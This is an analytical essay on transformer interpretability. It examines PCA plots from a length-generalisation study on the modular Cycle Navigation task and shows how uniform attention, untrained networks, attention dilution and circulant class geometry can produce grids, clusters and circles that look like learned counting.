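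The heads would make more sense if 0 and 2 were the two steps and 1 meant stay. But with that numbering, both of the paper's example strings would end at 4 instead of 2, and the remark about subtracting 0s and 1s would still be wrong. So the description contains at least one error, though this doesn't mean the network is faulty. The three counts add up to the length, so a network that has the length and the numbers of 0s and 2s can work out the number of 1s.

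### The plot after the first layer

The plot of activations after the first layer shows 512 strings on the first two principal components. In its caption, Delétang and colleagues write that the network clearly learns to count the 0s, 1s and 2s and "already separates the output classes very well". In the text, they use the plot to confirm their reading of the attention maps.

It is unclear whether these strings have length 20, as in the text, or 8, as in the caption. The caption of the last-layer plot first gives a length of 8, then mentions short sequences of length 20. Both captions open almost exactly like the one for the attention maps, where 8 agrees with the text, so the 8 seems likely to have been copied by mistake, and 20 is the better guess. Counting the dots at the readout position could settle it. If all three moves are equally likely, 512 random strings should produce about 38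 different dots at length 8 and about 90 at length 20.

Separation this early in the network would be a real finding, but the evidence for it is visual. The caption gives neither the explained variance nor the accuracy of a linear classifier, and "very well" could include some overlap. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the five colours separate among 38 dots or 90.

The counting claim has a different weakness. Averaging the tokens is enough to arrange the strings by their counts, as the next section derives, so a network could produce such a pattern without learning anything about the ring.

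### The plot after the last layer

According to the caption, the activations of short strings form five clear clusters after the last layer, just before the linear readout. As the strings get longer, the clusters drift toward the centre and mix.

If the network answers correctly at length 20, the classes should be separate there. The decay is more useful because it offers a clue to the failure. Delétang and colleagues attribute it to the division built into attention, which makes the weights add up to 1. Uniform attention therefore gives each token's share of the string rather than its count. Changing one stay into an increase alters two of the shares by 0.05 in a string of 20 moves, but by only 0.002 in a string of 500. As strings get longer, the dots keep their arrangement but crowd together, and the later layers can no longer tell the classes apart.

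This fits a network that gets gradually worse, but it is incomplete, because even perfectly precise shares don't determine the answer. One increase and one stay lead to place 1, while two of each lead to place 2, and the shares are one half each in both cases. To do well on lengths 1 to 40, the network must therefore also use the length. It can get this from the empty token, which makes up 1/(L + 1) of a uniform average over that token and L moves. Beyond 40 moves, this fraction is smaller than any in training. The clusters might mix because the classes crowd together, because the network handles the unfamiliar length wrongly, or for both reasons, and the plot doesn't show which.

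Crowding also doesn't explain why the transformer did so much better on Cycle Navigation than on parity, where its best score was 52.0 percent and chance is 50, because attention divides by the length in both tasks. One possible reason is that increases and decreases largely cancel in Cycle Navigation. If the three moves are equally likely, the difference u − d has a standard deviation of about 5 at 40 moves and 18 at 500, so about 97 percent of the longest test strings still have a difference between −40 and 40, the range possible in training. Nothing cancels in parity, so a random string of 500 tokens contains about 250 ones, while training strings never contained more than 40. This explanation is a guess, and it would apply only to a network that computes the difference.

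### Two other plots in the same paper

Delétang and colleagues have stronger grounds for interpreting their PCA of an RNN trained on parity. They predicted that if the RNN imitates a finite-state machine, its internal states should fall into a finite number of clusters. They found four, one for each combination of the result so far and the last token. The effect of the last token is unsurprising, since the RNN computes its new state directly from the old state and the current token. The RNN also solves the task at lengths up to 500, so the clusters come from a method that works.

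Even here the interpretation isn't quite consistent. Parity needs only two states, and the paper attributes the other two to the network also tracking whether the number of zeros is even. That would also give four states, but not the same four as combining the result with the last token. The strings 0 and 00 have the same result and the same last token, so they should share a cluster under that combination, but tracking the zeros would separate them because one zero is odd and two are even. According to the caption, the colours stand for the previous state and the current input, which supports the combination with the last token.

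The other plot concerns Reverse String, in which the network must output a string backwards. It compares a transformer's first-layer activations at length 40, the longest in training, with those at lengths 50 and 150. The activations at 50 look similar to those at 40, but those at 150 are completely different. Delétang and colleagues take this as support for their view that unfamiliar position codes cause the failure on long inputs. As with separation and overlap, the shift at 150 must also exist in the full activation space, but the similarity between 40 and 50 need not. The plot alone doesn't establish that the shift causes the errors.

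### Later scores on Cycle Navigation

Ruoss and colleagues tested that causal claim by changing the training. For each batch of strings they drew random positions between 1 and 2,048, sorted them, and gave the tokens the corresponding codes. A string of 40 moves might then occupy positions 12, 97, 130 and so on, up to nearly 2,048, so the codes for long test strings are no longer new. On Reverse String, the best score with relative codes rose from 58.3 to 95.1 percent, which is much stronger evidence than the plot. On Cycle Navigation they obtained the following scores, again averaged over lengths 41 to 500:

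| Position codes | Best, ordinary | Mean, ordinary | Best, randomised | Mean, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 33.9 ± 10.5 | – | – |
| Sine and cosine | 26.3 | 23.8 ± 1.4 | 59.0 | 30.3 ± 10.7 |
| Relative | 23.0 | 21.7 ± 0.8 | 58.8 | 45.9 ± 9.9 |
| ALiBi (penalty for distance) | 37.6 | 31.1 ± 3.8 | 29.8 | 26.3 ± 2.4 |
| RoPE (rotates queries and keys) | 23.6 | 22.3 ± 0.9 | 73.6 | 52.9 ± 15.3 |
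| Learned | 24.2 | 21.0 ± 1.2 | 49.7 | 31.9 ± 8.2 |

With ordinary positional encodings, most networks barely beat chance. Randomising the positions helped with every kind of encoding except ALiBi. Since the order of the moves doesn't matter in this task, leaving the random positions unsorted should do no harm, and with sine and cosine encodings it didn't (59.3 percent against 59.0). On most of the tasks where order does matter, leaving the positions unsorted brought the network down to chance.

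The result for RoPE is harder to explain. The task doesn't require positions, yet networks did better with randomised position codes than with none. The means differ by 19 points, which seems too large a gap to be chance with ten seeds each. Perhaps the codes let the network use a method other than plain averaging, or perhaps the random variation makes training more robust. Ruoss and colleagues don't analyse these networks' activations, so we can't assume that the 2022 plots apply to them. Even the best of these networks scored well below 90 percent. Ruoss and colleagues also tried a variant called geometric attention, which reached 41.3 percent.

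More recent work gives little reason to expect that standard transformers will master the longer strings. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts problems that require tracking a changing state into four levels of difficulty. The second level, called aperiodic, excludes machines that a repeated input can send round in a cycle. The paper proves that some problems at this level fall outside the class on which researchers believe transformers generalise to longer inputs. Cycle Navigation belongs to the third level, because five increases bring the walker back to the start. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues turned a harder task, composing permutations, into lines of code that occasionally print the current state. Transformers still failed, but some linear RNNs, whose memory updates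 are linear, did well. In *Tasklets* (2026), a benchmark of 16 small tasks, both linear RNNs and transformer-style attention models scored near zero on state tracking, while nonlinear RNNs did substantially better.

*Extending SSMs with the Exponentially Weighted Signature* (2026) describes a state-space model, a relative of the linear RNN, that reached 99.99 percent accuracy on Cycle Navigation itself. It was tested on 8,192 new strings of 40 to 256 moves, an easier range than 41 to 500 but one that still extends far beyond the longest strings used to train the DeepMind transformer. The model has about 92,000 parameters, compared with the transformer's 249,000 or so.

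## Why averaging places inputs on a triangular grid

After the first layer, the plot of Cycle Navigation arranges strings by how many of each move they contain. If the readout position attends equally to every token, its output is an average, and averaging three kinds of token produces this arrangement without any learning. A little algebra then gives each dot's position and colour. Delétang and colleagues take the arrangement as a sign that the network has learned to count, but equal attention could also explain it.

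### The output of uniform attention

A string of L moves occupies L + 1 positions, because of the empty token, so under uniform attention each position has the weight 1/(L + 1). Without position codes, all stays have the same value vector. Call it v₀, and call the vectors for increase, decrease and the empty token v₁, v₂ and v∅. (In a layer with several heads, let each of these stand for what the token contributes once the layer has merged the heads.) For a string with the count triple (s, u, d), the output at the readout position is

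$$o = \frac{s\,v_0 + u\,v_1 + d\,v_2 + v_\varnothing}{L+1}$$

The string 0 1 0 2 1 1, for example, gives (2v₀ + 3v₁ + v₂ + v∅)/7. Among strings of one length, the number of stays is L − u − d, and substituting this gives

$$o = \frac{L\,v_0 + v_\varnothing}{L+1} + \frac{u}{L+1}\,(v_1 - v_0) + \frac{d}{L+1}\,(v_2 - v_0)$$

The first term is the same for every string of that length. The other two terms add u equal steps in one fixed direction and d equal steps in another. All the outputs therefore lie on a plane, in a regular grid, however many entries the vectors have. The residual connection adds the old vector of the empty token, which is also the same for every string, so it shifts the plane without changing the pattern. Only two principal components have any variance, so a plot of them explains 100 percent of it. If v₀, v₁ and v₂ lie on one straight line, a single component is enough.

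The grid is a triangle because u and d can't be negative and can't add up to more than L. Its corners are the strings with only one kind of move, and its side lengths are proportional to the distances between the three value vectors.

Position codes added to the token vectors disturb the triangular grid only if they make the attention weights uneven. Under uniform attention, they contribute their average over all positions, which is the same for every string of a given length.

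### The colours at length 8

At L = 8 there are 45 count triples, so there are 45 dots. The drawing below shows each dot as a digit, which is the correct answer for that triple, (u − d) mod 5. The string of eight stays is at the top, the string of eight decreases is at the bottom left, and the string of eight increases is at the bottom right.

```
        0
       4 1
      3 0 2
     2 4 1 3
    1 3 0 2 4
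   0 2 4 1 3 0
  4 1 3 0 2 4 1
 3 0 2 4 1 3 0 2
2 4 1 3 0 2 4 1 3
```

The difference u − d is constant down each column and increases by 1 per column, from −8 on the left to 8 on the right. Each of the 17 columns has one colour, and the colours repeat every five columns. The answers 0, 1 and 4 have three columns each (−5, 0 and 5 for the answer 0) and the answers 2 and 3 have four each, but every answer has nine dots.

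No linear classifier can separate these classes. The bottom row contains the triples (0, 0, 8), (0, 1, 7) and (0, 5, 3), with the answers 2, 4 and 2, and the second lies on the line between the other two. If a linear classifier gets the outer two right, its score for 2 minus its score for 4 is positive at both. This difference changes linearly along the line, so it is also positive at the middle dot, which the classifier therefore gets wrong. The omitted components don't change this, because the plane holds all the variance.

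The classes in this plot are separated in the sense that no two strings with different answers share a dot, so a later layer could in principle work out the answer from the dot's position. But the classes aren't linearly separable, and they don't form regions. Changing one move in a string changes u − d by 1 or 2, so none of a dot's nearest neighbours shares its colour. The six neighbours of an interior dot include all four other colours.

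A linear classifier still does much better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. Five linear scores are enough to answer 4, 0 and 1 in the three middle columns, 3 everywhere to their left and 2 everywhere to their right. This rule gets 4,723 of the 6,561 strings of eight moves right, or 72 percent, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel in most strings. At length 20 it gets about 54 percent. A linear probe that scores 72 percent on strings of eight moves may therefore be using only a plain average of the tokens.

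### What length does to the grid

Longer strings produce more points in a smaller space. The three token shares of each string give the coordinates of a point. Exchanging one move for another in a string of length L raises one share by 1/L and lowers another by 1/L, so neighbouring points are √2/L apart. If the moves are independent and equally likely, each share has variance 2/(9L), and the three variances sum to 2/(3L). By symmetry, this total divides equally between the two axes of the plane, so the standard deviation along each axis is 1/√(3L).

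| Moves L | Grid points | Distance between neighbours | Spread per axis | Distance ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45 | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 231 | 0.071 | 0.129 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 861 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 125,751 | 0.0028 | 0.026 | 0.11 |

The empty token's weight shrinks all of these distances slightly further in the attention output, by a factor of L/(L + 1), and the value vectors set the overall scale. Plotting software usually stretches the axes to fill the frame, so a reader who looks at one length at a time sees only the last column. The later layers have fixed weights and receive the distances without this stretching. The distance between neighbours is 12.5 times smaller at 500 moves than at 40, the longest length in training.

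Besides separating crowded points, the network also needs the length, because inputs with the same shares can have different answers. The count triples (2, 4, 2), of length 8, and (5, 10, 5), of length 20, both have a quarter stays, half increases and a quarter decreases. But the first leads to place 4 − 2 = 2 and the second to 10 − 5 = 5, which is place 0.

The empty token's weight is 1/9 in the first string and 1/21 in the second, so the two attention outputs differ. Dividing the weight on increases by the weight on the empty token gives the exact count of increases, since (4/9)/(1/9) = 4 and (10/21)/(1/21) = 10. Attention doesn't perform this division, so later parts of the network have to do it or do without it.

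A plot made at one length can't show any of this, because v∅/(L + 1) is then a constant and PCA subtracts it with the mean. If the experimenter pools several lengths, the outputs lie in a pyramid whose base has the corners v₀, v₁ and v₂ and whose tip is v∅. Each length has its own triangular slice, parallel to the base, at 1/(L + 1) of the pyramid's height. Strings of one move lie halfway up, strings of 40 moves at 0.024 of the height, and strings of 500 moves at 0.002. All the test strings in Cycle Navigation therefore lie in a thin layer between the base and the lowest slice from training.

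### Where the derivation stops holding

Real heads don't all attend uniformly. A head that attends only to the stays always returns v₀, so it contributes nothing to the grid. A partly selective head makes the grid's steps uneven. For example, if it gives each stay twice the weight of any other token, at length 8 the first stay raises the total weight on stays by 0.20 and the eighth raises it by 0.07.

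For a single head of this kind, the dots move closer together in one part of the triangle and further apart in another, but they stay on a plane, and straight rows of dots stay straight. This is because all the weights in a string have the same denominator, so the condition s + u + d = L remains linear in them. Heads that weight tokens differently have different denominators. When the layer adds their outputs, the sheet of dots bends out of the plane and the third component begins to explain some of the variance.

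Layer normalisation also bends the sheet, because it divides each vector by its own standard deviation. The feed-forward part then folds the sheet. With the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, each hidden unit can add one straight crease. Each of the five blocks in the network of Delétang and colleagues has both parts, so a plot of activations after the whole first block would show a distorted grid even if its attention were exactly uniform. The explained variance would indicate how far the block has gone beyond averaging.

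Bending the grid can also make the classes linearly separable. At length 8 this can happen too easily, because the grid has only 45 dots in 64 dimensions. A linear probe that classifies the full activations perfectly might then reflect only a slight bend in the grid. At length 20 the grid has 231 dots, and a probe no longer succeeds automatically.

### The same grid before training

The derivation does not depend on training. It needs nearly equal attention weights and a fixed vector for each kind of token, and a freshly initialised network often has both. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, draw their initial attention weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice. In a network of width 64 initialised this way, whose vectors have entries of about size 1, the entries of the queries and keys are about 0.02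 × √64 = 0.16 in size, and the scaled scores are about 0.16², or 0.026. The attention weights then differ by only a few percent.

Some networks start with larger weights, which makes their attention uneven even before training. This distorts the grid but doesn't remove it. Without position codes, an untrained network ignores token order just as a trained one does, so it also produces one dot, of one colour, for each count triple.

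The positions of the dots don't depend on the ring of five. Colouring the same 45 dots by (u − d) mod 7, or by (s + 3u) mod 4, would also give one colour per dot. The grid alone is therefore no evidence that a network has learned to count, let alone to count around a cycle. The published analysis of the Cycle Navigation transformer doesn't include a plot of the same network before training, although this comparison would have been easy to make.

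The shape of the triangle can be evidence of learning, however. Random vectors with many entries are all roughly the same distance apart, so an untrained network should produce a nearly equilateral triangle, with about equal variance along the first two components. A network that has learned the task might stretch the grid along u − d and flatten it in the other direction, since the number of stays doesn't affect the answer. In the extreme case, v₀ lies halfway between v₁ and v₂, and the 45 dots collapse onto 17 points on a line, one for each value of u − d. Comparing the first two eigenvalues before and after training would show whether the grid has stretched.

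### Published results on untrained networks

The problem isn't specific to PCA. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The then-standard analyses found brain regions that appeared to respond. According to the paper, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis. For the first-layer plot, the obvious alternative is that the layer averages its inputs. This is an unusually good alternative because it predicts the position of every dot.

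Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained and randomised language models of the Pythia family. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. A language model then described when each direction is active, and the score measured how well the description predicted the direction's activity. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained network and its randomised copies overlapped. In smaller models, the trained network scored higher.

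In their negative control, every occurrence of a token got a new random vector instead of the token's usual fixed one, and the scores fell almost to chance. Much of the apparent structure in the randomised networks therefore comes from each token always having the same vector. The grid depends on this too, because without a common v₀ for all stays there would be no regular steps. Trained networks did differ from randomised ones in later layers, where their directions responded to a wider range of tokens, while those of the randomised networks mostly kept responding to one or a few.

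Some tests do distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in single dimensions of three language models and repeated the search on untrained copies. None of 175 candidates reached the threshold in the copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and only 11 did in the copy of Mistral 7B.

Zhong and Andreas report the results closest to counting around a cycle. They trained only the token vectors, the position codes and the final readout of their "random transformers", leaving the inner layers at their random initial values. With two layers and a width of 1,024, these networks learned to add two numbers modulo 199 without error on new pairs. The learned token vectors formed circles when projected onto the first and third principal components, much as in fully trained networks. The activations were also unusually concentrated,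 with ten components holding 64 percent of the variance after the first layer, compared with 21.5 percent in a fully trained network. Zhong and Andreas conclude that training the token vectors steers the activations into a small subspace in which the random layers already perform the task.

Untrained networks do not produce these circles. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the readout, leaving everything before it random, accuracy was 47.9 percent on the training pairs and 0.4 percent on new ones, close to the 0.5 percent expected from guessing among 199 answers. An average of two random token vectors identifies the two numbers in the input but does not encode their sum, so the readout can only memorise pairs. Cycle Navigation, by contrast, has only three kinds of move, so the proportions of each in a string fit on a plane, and strings with nearby counts are close together even before training.

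Parenthesis balancing is more like Cycle Navigation in this respect, since it has only two input symbols and the answer depends partly on how many of each appear. Training only the readout gave 92.3 percent on this task, but this is hard to interpret because the fully trained network of the same width scored exactly the same. Perhaps both learned the same shortcut, such as comparing the two counts and ignoring the order.

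Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) give the best reply to strong claims about random transformers in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* They found that the random transformer of Zhong and Andreas adds decimal numbers perfectly with two layers but gets only 23.5 percent right with eight and 22.9 percent with sixteen. They attribute this to rank collapse, in which each random layer mixes the tokens further until the vectors at different positions are nearly the same. On ordinary text, the covariance between tokens was about 25 times larger with 32 layers than with two. This limits what can be attributed to random layers deep in a network, but it hardly affects the argument about the grid, which concerns a single layer.

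Another of their experiments supports that argument. They built a transformer, MixiT, whose attention weights are random, fixed and independent of the input, and trained all its other parts. It added numbers modulo 599 perfectly, as did a fully trained transformer. When the task was to look up a value by its key among up to 30 pairs, MixiT scored 11 percent and the fully trained transformer scored 100 percent. So for modular addition, the embeddings and feed-forward layers can do all the learning while attention only mixes tokens. When they do, an attention pattern that looks like counting gives no information about what the network has learned.

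Two recent papers examine what fixed random layers can do. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer with entirely random weights, including its embeddings, can reproduce a kernel estimator if the prompt supplies what the weights lack. A kernel estimator predicts a value by averaging known examples according to their similarity to the new case. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a frozen random transformer with six layers learned something about copying and addition, but less than trained networks did. On a third task, CA R90, it still did no better than guessing after 50,000 steps, even on its training data. CA R90 is presumably the cellular automaton Rule 90, in which each cell becomes the sum of its two neighbours modulo 2.

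### Dilution in theory, and what helps

The shrinking distance between neighbouring dots is an instance of a general limit. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), Hahn first considers hard attention, in which a position attends only to the token with the highest score, and proves that such a transformer can't compute parity for all lengths. One can always fix some input bits so that the output depends on only a limited number of the others. In a long enough string, some free bit then has no effect on the output, but flipping it changes the parity, so the transformer must be wrong on one of the two strings.

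Ordinary attention gives some weight to every token, so this proof doesn't cover it. Hahn's lemma for that case, as summarised in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022), is that changing one token in an input of length n changes the output by at most a constant divided by n. Two long strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities but almost the same output, so the network can't be confident about both. The probability it gives to the correct answer approaches one half as n grows.

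The ring of five is equally sensitive, because changing any move changes the answer. A string that contains all three moves also has neighbours with each of the other four answers. If the network answers all of these correctly, its five scores must be nearly equal, and each probability approaches one fifth as the strings get longer.

A transformer can, however, be correct even when its confidence is low. Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly at every length, and they confirmed this on strings of up to 1,000 tokens. Its first layer is a simple case of the grid argument. They set the queries and keys to zero, so attention is exactly uniform, and the output holds k/n, the share of 1s, along with 1/n from an extra token that serves the same purpose as the empty token in Cycle Navigation.

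They avoid having to divide one by the other. Each position i also has a code equal to i/n, and the feed-forward part compares this with k/n. Only the position whose number equals k responds:

$$\frac{\max(0,k-i-1) - 2\max(0,k-i) + \max(0,k-i+1)}{n} = \begin{cases} 1/n & \text{if } i = k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and the other favours even ones, so the difference between their outputs shows whether k is odd or even. The final score always has the right sign but is extremely small. For even n, its magnitude is 2 tanh(c)/n², where the constant c sets how strongly the two heads favour their positions. With c = 1 and n = 500, the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5000015.

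This construction uses positions to measure a count, although the order of the tokens is irrelevant to the task. This may partly explain why, in experiments by Ruoss and colleagues, some networks with randomised position codes did better on Cycle Navigation than networks with no position codes. No one seems to have checked whether those networks use positions in this way.

The first of Chiang and Cholak's two remedies for the weak signal is layer normalisation. They add a layer that cancels everything except the final score and its negative, then rescales the vector to a standard size. A score of 0.000006 becomes as large as a score of 6, so the network can be made arbitrarily confident at any input length. This works only if normalisation divides by the exact standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to prevent division by zero, and in Chiang and Cholak's experiments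 this made confidence fall with length again, though more slowly than without normalisation.

The cancelling is essential because, in the triangular grid, the differences between strings shrink but the average of the value vectors doesn't, so normalising the whole vector leaves the dots as crowded as before. Delétang and colleagues' transformer had layer normalisation in every block and still did worse on longer strings.

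The second remedy is to multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of n. Chiang and Cholak introduced it for a task that depends only on the first token. If the first token has a score of 3 and all others have 0, its weight is 34 percent in an input of 40 tokens but only 4 percent in one of 500. With a score of 1.5 times the natural logarithm of n, its weight is 87 percent at 40 tokens and 96 percent at 500. The change also helped machine translation on longer sentences. Multiplying doesn't change uniform attention, because equal scores remain equal. A counting head has to keep its weights spread over the whole string, so this remedy can't restore the lost distance between dots.

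These constructions show what a transformer can represent, but they don't show that training will find such a solution. Chiang and Cholak report that transformers failed to learn parity in practice.

### Small transformers trained to count

In *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied a task in which the network outputs, for each token in a sequence, the number of times that token occurs in the sequence. Given A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. They used one-layer networks without positional encodings, mostly on sequences of 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32.

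A transformer can solve the counting task in at least two ways. In relation-based counting, each position compares its own token with all the others, and attention collects the matches along a single direction. The feed-forward part then only has to measure how far the activation has moved in that direction, and one hidden unit can be enough for this. In inventory-based counting, attention mixes all tokens without comparing them, and the feed-forward part works out how much of the mixture comes from the position's own token. This requires at least one hidden unit per token in the alphabet. The triangular grid is an inventory of this kind for an alphabet of three moves.

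A position that attends only to copies of its own token gets the same average for three copies as for four. If the sequence begins with an extra start token and the position attends equally to it, the start token's weight is 1/4 with three copies and 1/5 with four, so the count can be read from that weight. Behrens and colleagues found that networks with the start token could count by relation with very few hidden units. Without the start token, attention's built-in division hindered a counting direction, and the networks needed a larger feed-forward part that stored an inventory.

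The start token thus plays the same role as the empty token in Cycle Navigation, so the DeepMind network plausibly used its empty token in this way. Behrens and colleagues support their account by constructing weights by hand for each method and checking that trained networks succeed at about the sizes the constructions require. They also inspected the trained weights, and relied mainly on this inspection rather than on causal interventions. All sequences within each experiment had the same length, so none of these networks had to handle dilution.

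## Why remainders appear as clusters and circles

Averaging the tokens sorts strings of eight moves into 17 columns, one for each value of u − d, and the five answers repeat across them. Delétang and colleagues found five clusters after the last layer, one per answer, so the layers in between must bring columns with the same answer together. One natural way to do this is to wrap the row of columns around a circle, and researchers have found such circles in several networks trained on modular arithmetic. But circles can also appear in PCA plots for other reasons, which are hard to rule out with only five answers.

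### Wrapping the columns around a circle

Take the difference t = u − d and turn it into an angle, with 72 degrees for each step:

$$t \mapsto \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{5},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{5}\right)$$

The differences −5, 0 and 5 all map to 0 degrees, and −4, 1 and 6 map to 72 degrees. The 17 columns therefore map to only five points, which a linear readout can separate. The readout gives place c the score cos(2π(t − c)/5), which is a weighted sum of the two coordinates because cos(α − β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β. The correct place scores 1, its two neighbours on the ring score 0.31, and the other two score −0.81.

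A linear map can't wrap the differences around. If it sends the differences 0 and 5 to the same point, it sends everything between them there too, and all the answers merge. The feed-forward part of a layer has to supply the bends. With ReLU, each hidden unit can add one bend to the line, so a simple construction uses 15 bends for strings of eight moves, one at each difference from −7 to 7, and 79 for strings of 40.

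Outside the range of differences seen in training, the last straight piece continues. In the construction for 40 moves, a difference of 45 should land at (1, 0) but lands near (4.5, 4.8), and the readout outputs 1 instead of 0. It outputs 1 for every difference from 42 upwards. This can't be the main reason for the DeepMind network's errors, because differences beyond 40 are rare even in the longest test strings. A real network starts from token shares, so it also has to adjust its creases to the length of the string.

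### Five equidistant clusters

Suppose the later layers have contracted each answer class to a tight cluster. The plot then depends almost entirely on the five class means. Let μ₀ to μ₄ be these means after subtracting their average, and let G be the 5 × 5 matrix of their dot products, $G_{ab} = \mu_a \cdot \mu_b$. If all classes have equally many inputs, the clusters' coordinates along a principal component are the entries of an eigenvector of G, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are proportional to the variances along the components.

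The readout works at least as well when the five means form a regular simplex, with every pair the same distance apart, as when they form a circle. Three equidistant points form a triangle, four form a tetrahedron, and five need four dimensions. If each mean has length 1, G has 1 on its diagonal and −0.25 everywhere else. Every nonzero vector whose entries add up to zero is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.25, and four such vectors can be mutually perpendicular. The first two principal components therefore hold exactly half of the variance between classes, and any other plane in the four-dimensional space would hold the same amount. In a real network, small irregularities in the activations determine which plane PCA returns.

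How the classes appear depends on the plane chosen for the plot. One plane shows a regular pentagon. Another shows classes 0, 1 and 2 at the corners of a triangle, with 3 and 4 on top of each other in the middle, even though 3 and 4 are as far apart in the full space as any other two classes.

Training for confident answers favours the simplex. With class means of length 1 and matching readout weights, the correct remainder's score exceeds the runner-up's by 1.25 on the simplex but only 0.69 on the circle. Researchers have seen simplexes in image classifiers trained long past the point of zero errors, a pattern called neural collapse. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that in modular addition the representations follow the geometry of the task instead. The paper examines why a network should arrive at a circle when it receives only class labels, which don't encode that 1 lies between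 0 and 2. In one explanation it cites, from a 2024 study by Muşat, weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) keeps the classifier from overfitting individual sums, which creates a force that eventually arranges the embeddings in circles or grids.

### Similarity that depends only on distance around the ring

A much weaker condition than a circular algorithm is enough to produce a circular plot. Suppose the dot product of two class means depends only on how far apart the classes are on the ring. It is g₀ for a class with itself, g₁ for neighbours and g₂ for classes two places apart. Each row of G is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes G a circulant matrix. The eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are waves around the ring, cos(2πkc/5) and sin(2πkc/5) for place c, and both waves of a pair have the same eigenvalue:

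$$\lambda_k = g_0 + 2g_1\cos\frac{2\pi k}{5} + 2g_2\cos\frac{4\pi k}{5}, \qquad \lambda_1 - \lambda_2 = \sqrt{5}\,(g_1 - g_2)$$

On a ring of five, only the Fourier frequencies k = 1 and k = 2 matter. If neighbouring classes are more similar than classes two places apart, frequency 1 has the larger eigenvalue, and the plot shows a regular pentagon with the classes in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. If neighbouring classes are less similar, frequency 2 has the larger eigenvalue. Each successive class is then rotated by 144 degrees, so the order around the pentagon is 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. If the two similarities are equal, the class means form a simplex. The derivation makes no assumption about how the network computes its answers.

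A network that would otherwise place its classes at the corners of a simplex can still produce the ring order if its activations slightly mix neighbouring counts. Suppose its activation at each dot of the triangular grid is 70 percent the correct corner of the simplex and 30 percent the average of the corners for the six neighbouring dots. Away from the edges of the grid, four of those six are one place away on the ring and two are two places away. The mean for class 0 is then 70 percent its own corner, 10 percent each of corners 1 and 4, and 5 percent each of corners 2 and 3. PCA shows a regular pentagon that holds 59 percent of the variance between classes, and its order, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, comes entirely from the input grid.

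If a network stores the waves of both frequencies with equal strength, its class means are equidistant and form a simplex. Finding a simplex therefore doesn't rule out that the network calculates with circles.

The same argument explains circles in language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) assumes that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. It proves that the embeddings of the months, projected by PCA, then consist of Fourier waves, and finds that the assumption describes real text accurately. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other groups and derives the circle of fifths in embeddings of musical chords. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) studies physical systems whose statistics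 are the same at every lattice site. It relates their principal components to the lattice's natural waves, and the eigenvalues to the Fourier transform of the sampled configurations. In all these cases the circle follows from the statistics of the data, so a circle of months is not evidence that a language model can count months.

With five classes, even the order of the clusters is weak evidence. Five labels can be arranged around a circle in twelve ways, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and two of these are the orders for frequencies 1 and 2. A pentagon drawn from an arbitrary plane of a simplex would match one of them with probability 1/6. The twelve months can be arranged in nearly 20 million ways, so a match by chance is implausible.

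### Arcs and waves without a ring

PCA also bends straight sequences. Imagine five class means that form an open row, with each step from one class to the next having length 1 and going in a new direction at right angles to all earlier ones. Classes 0 and 4 are then twice as far apart as neighbours, and nothing connects them. Yet the first two components arrange the five means in an arc, in the order 0 to 4. If the plotting software stretches both axes to fill the frame, the arc can pass for a ring with a wide gap. The variances distinguish these cases better than the picture does:

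| Arrangement of the class means | Share of between-class variance per component | First two components |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 25, 25, 25, 25% | Arbitrary plane |
| Simplex, blurred as above | 29, 29, 21, 21% | Pentagon in ring order |
| Circle of frequency 1 | 50, 50, 0, 0% | Pentagon in ring order |
| Open row | 65, 18, 10, 7% | Arc |

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyses the open row for very long walks. The walker takes n steps in random directions in a space with many more than n dimensions, so the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. In the limit, the position along component k after t steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Component k holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61 percent for the first component and 15 percent for the second. Plotting these two against each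 other gives a parabola. Higher components give Lissajous curves, the looping paths of a point that oscillates sideways and up and down at the same time.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's derivation is loose at one step. It replaces the open walk with a closed one, whose eigenvalues come in equal pairs, but the final formula describes the single half-waves of an open walk. The formula still holds up, and a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched it closely. They were studying how a network's weights change during training. The path of an image classifier with about 25 million weights looked very much like a random walk in the middle of training, so a smooth curve in such a plot doesn't necessarily reflect a meaningful change in training.

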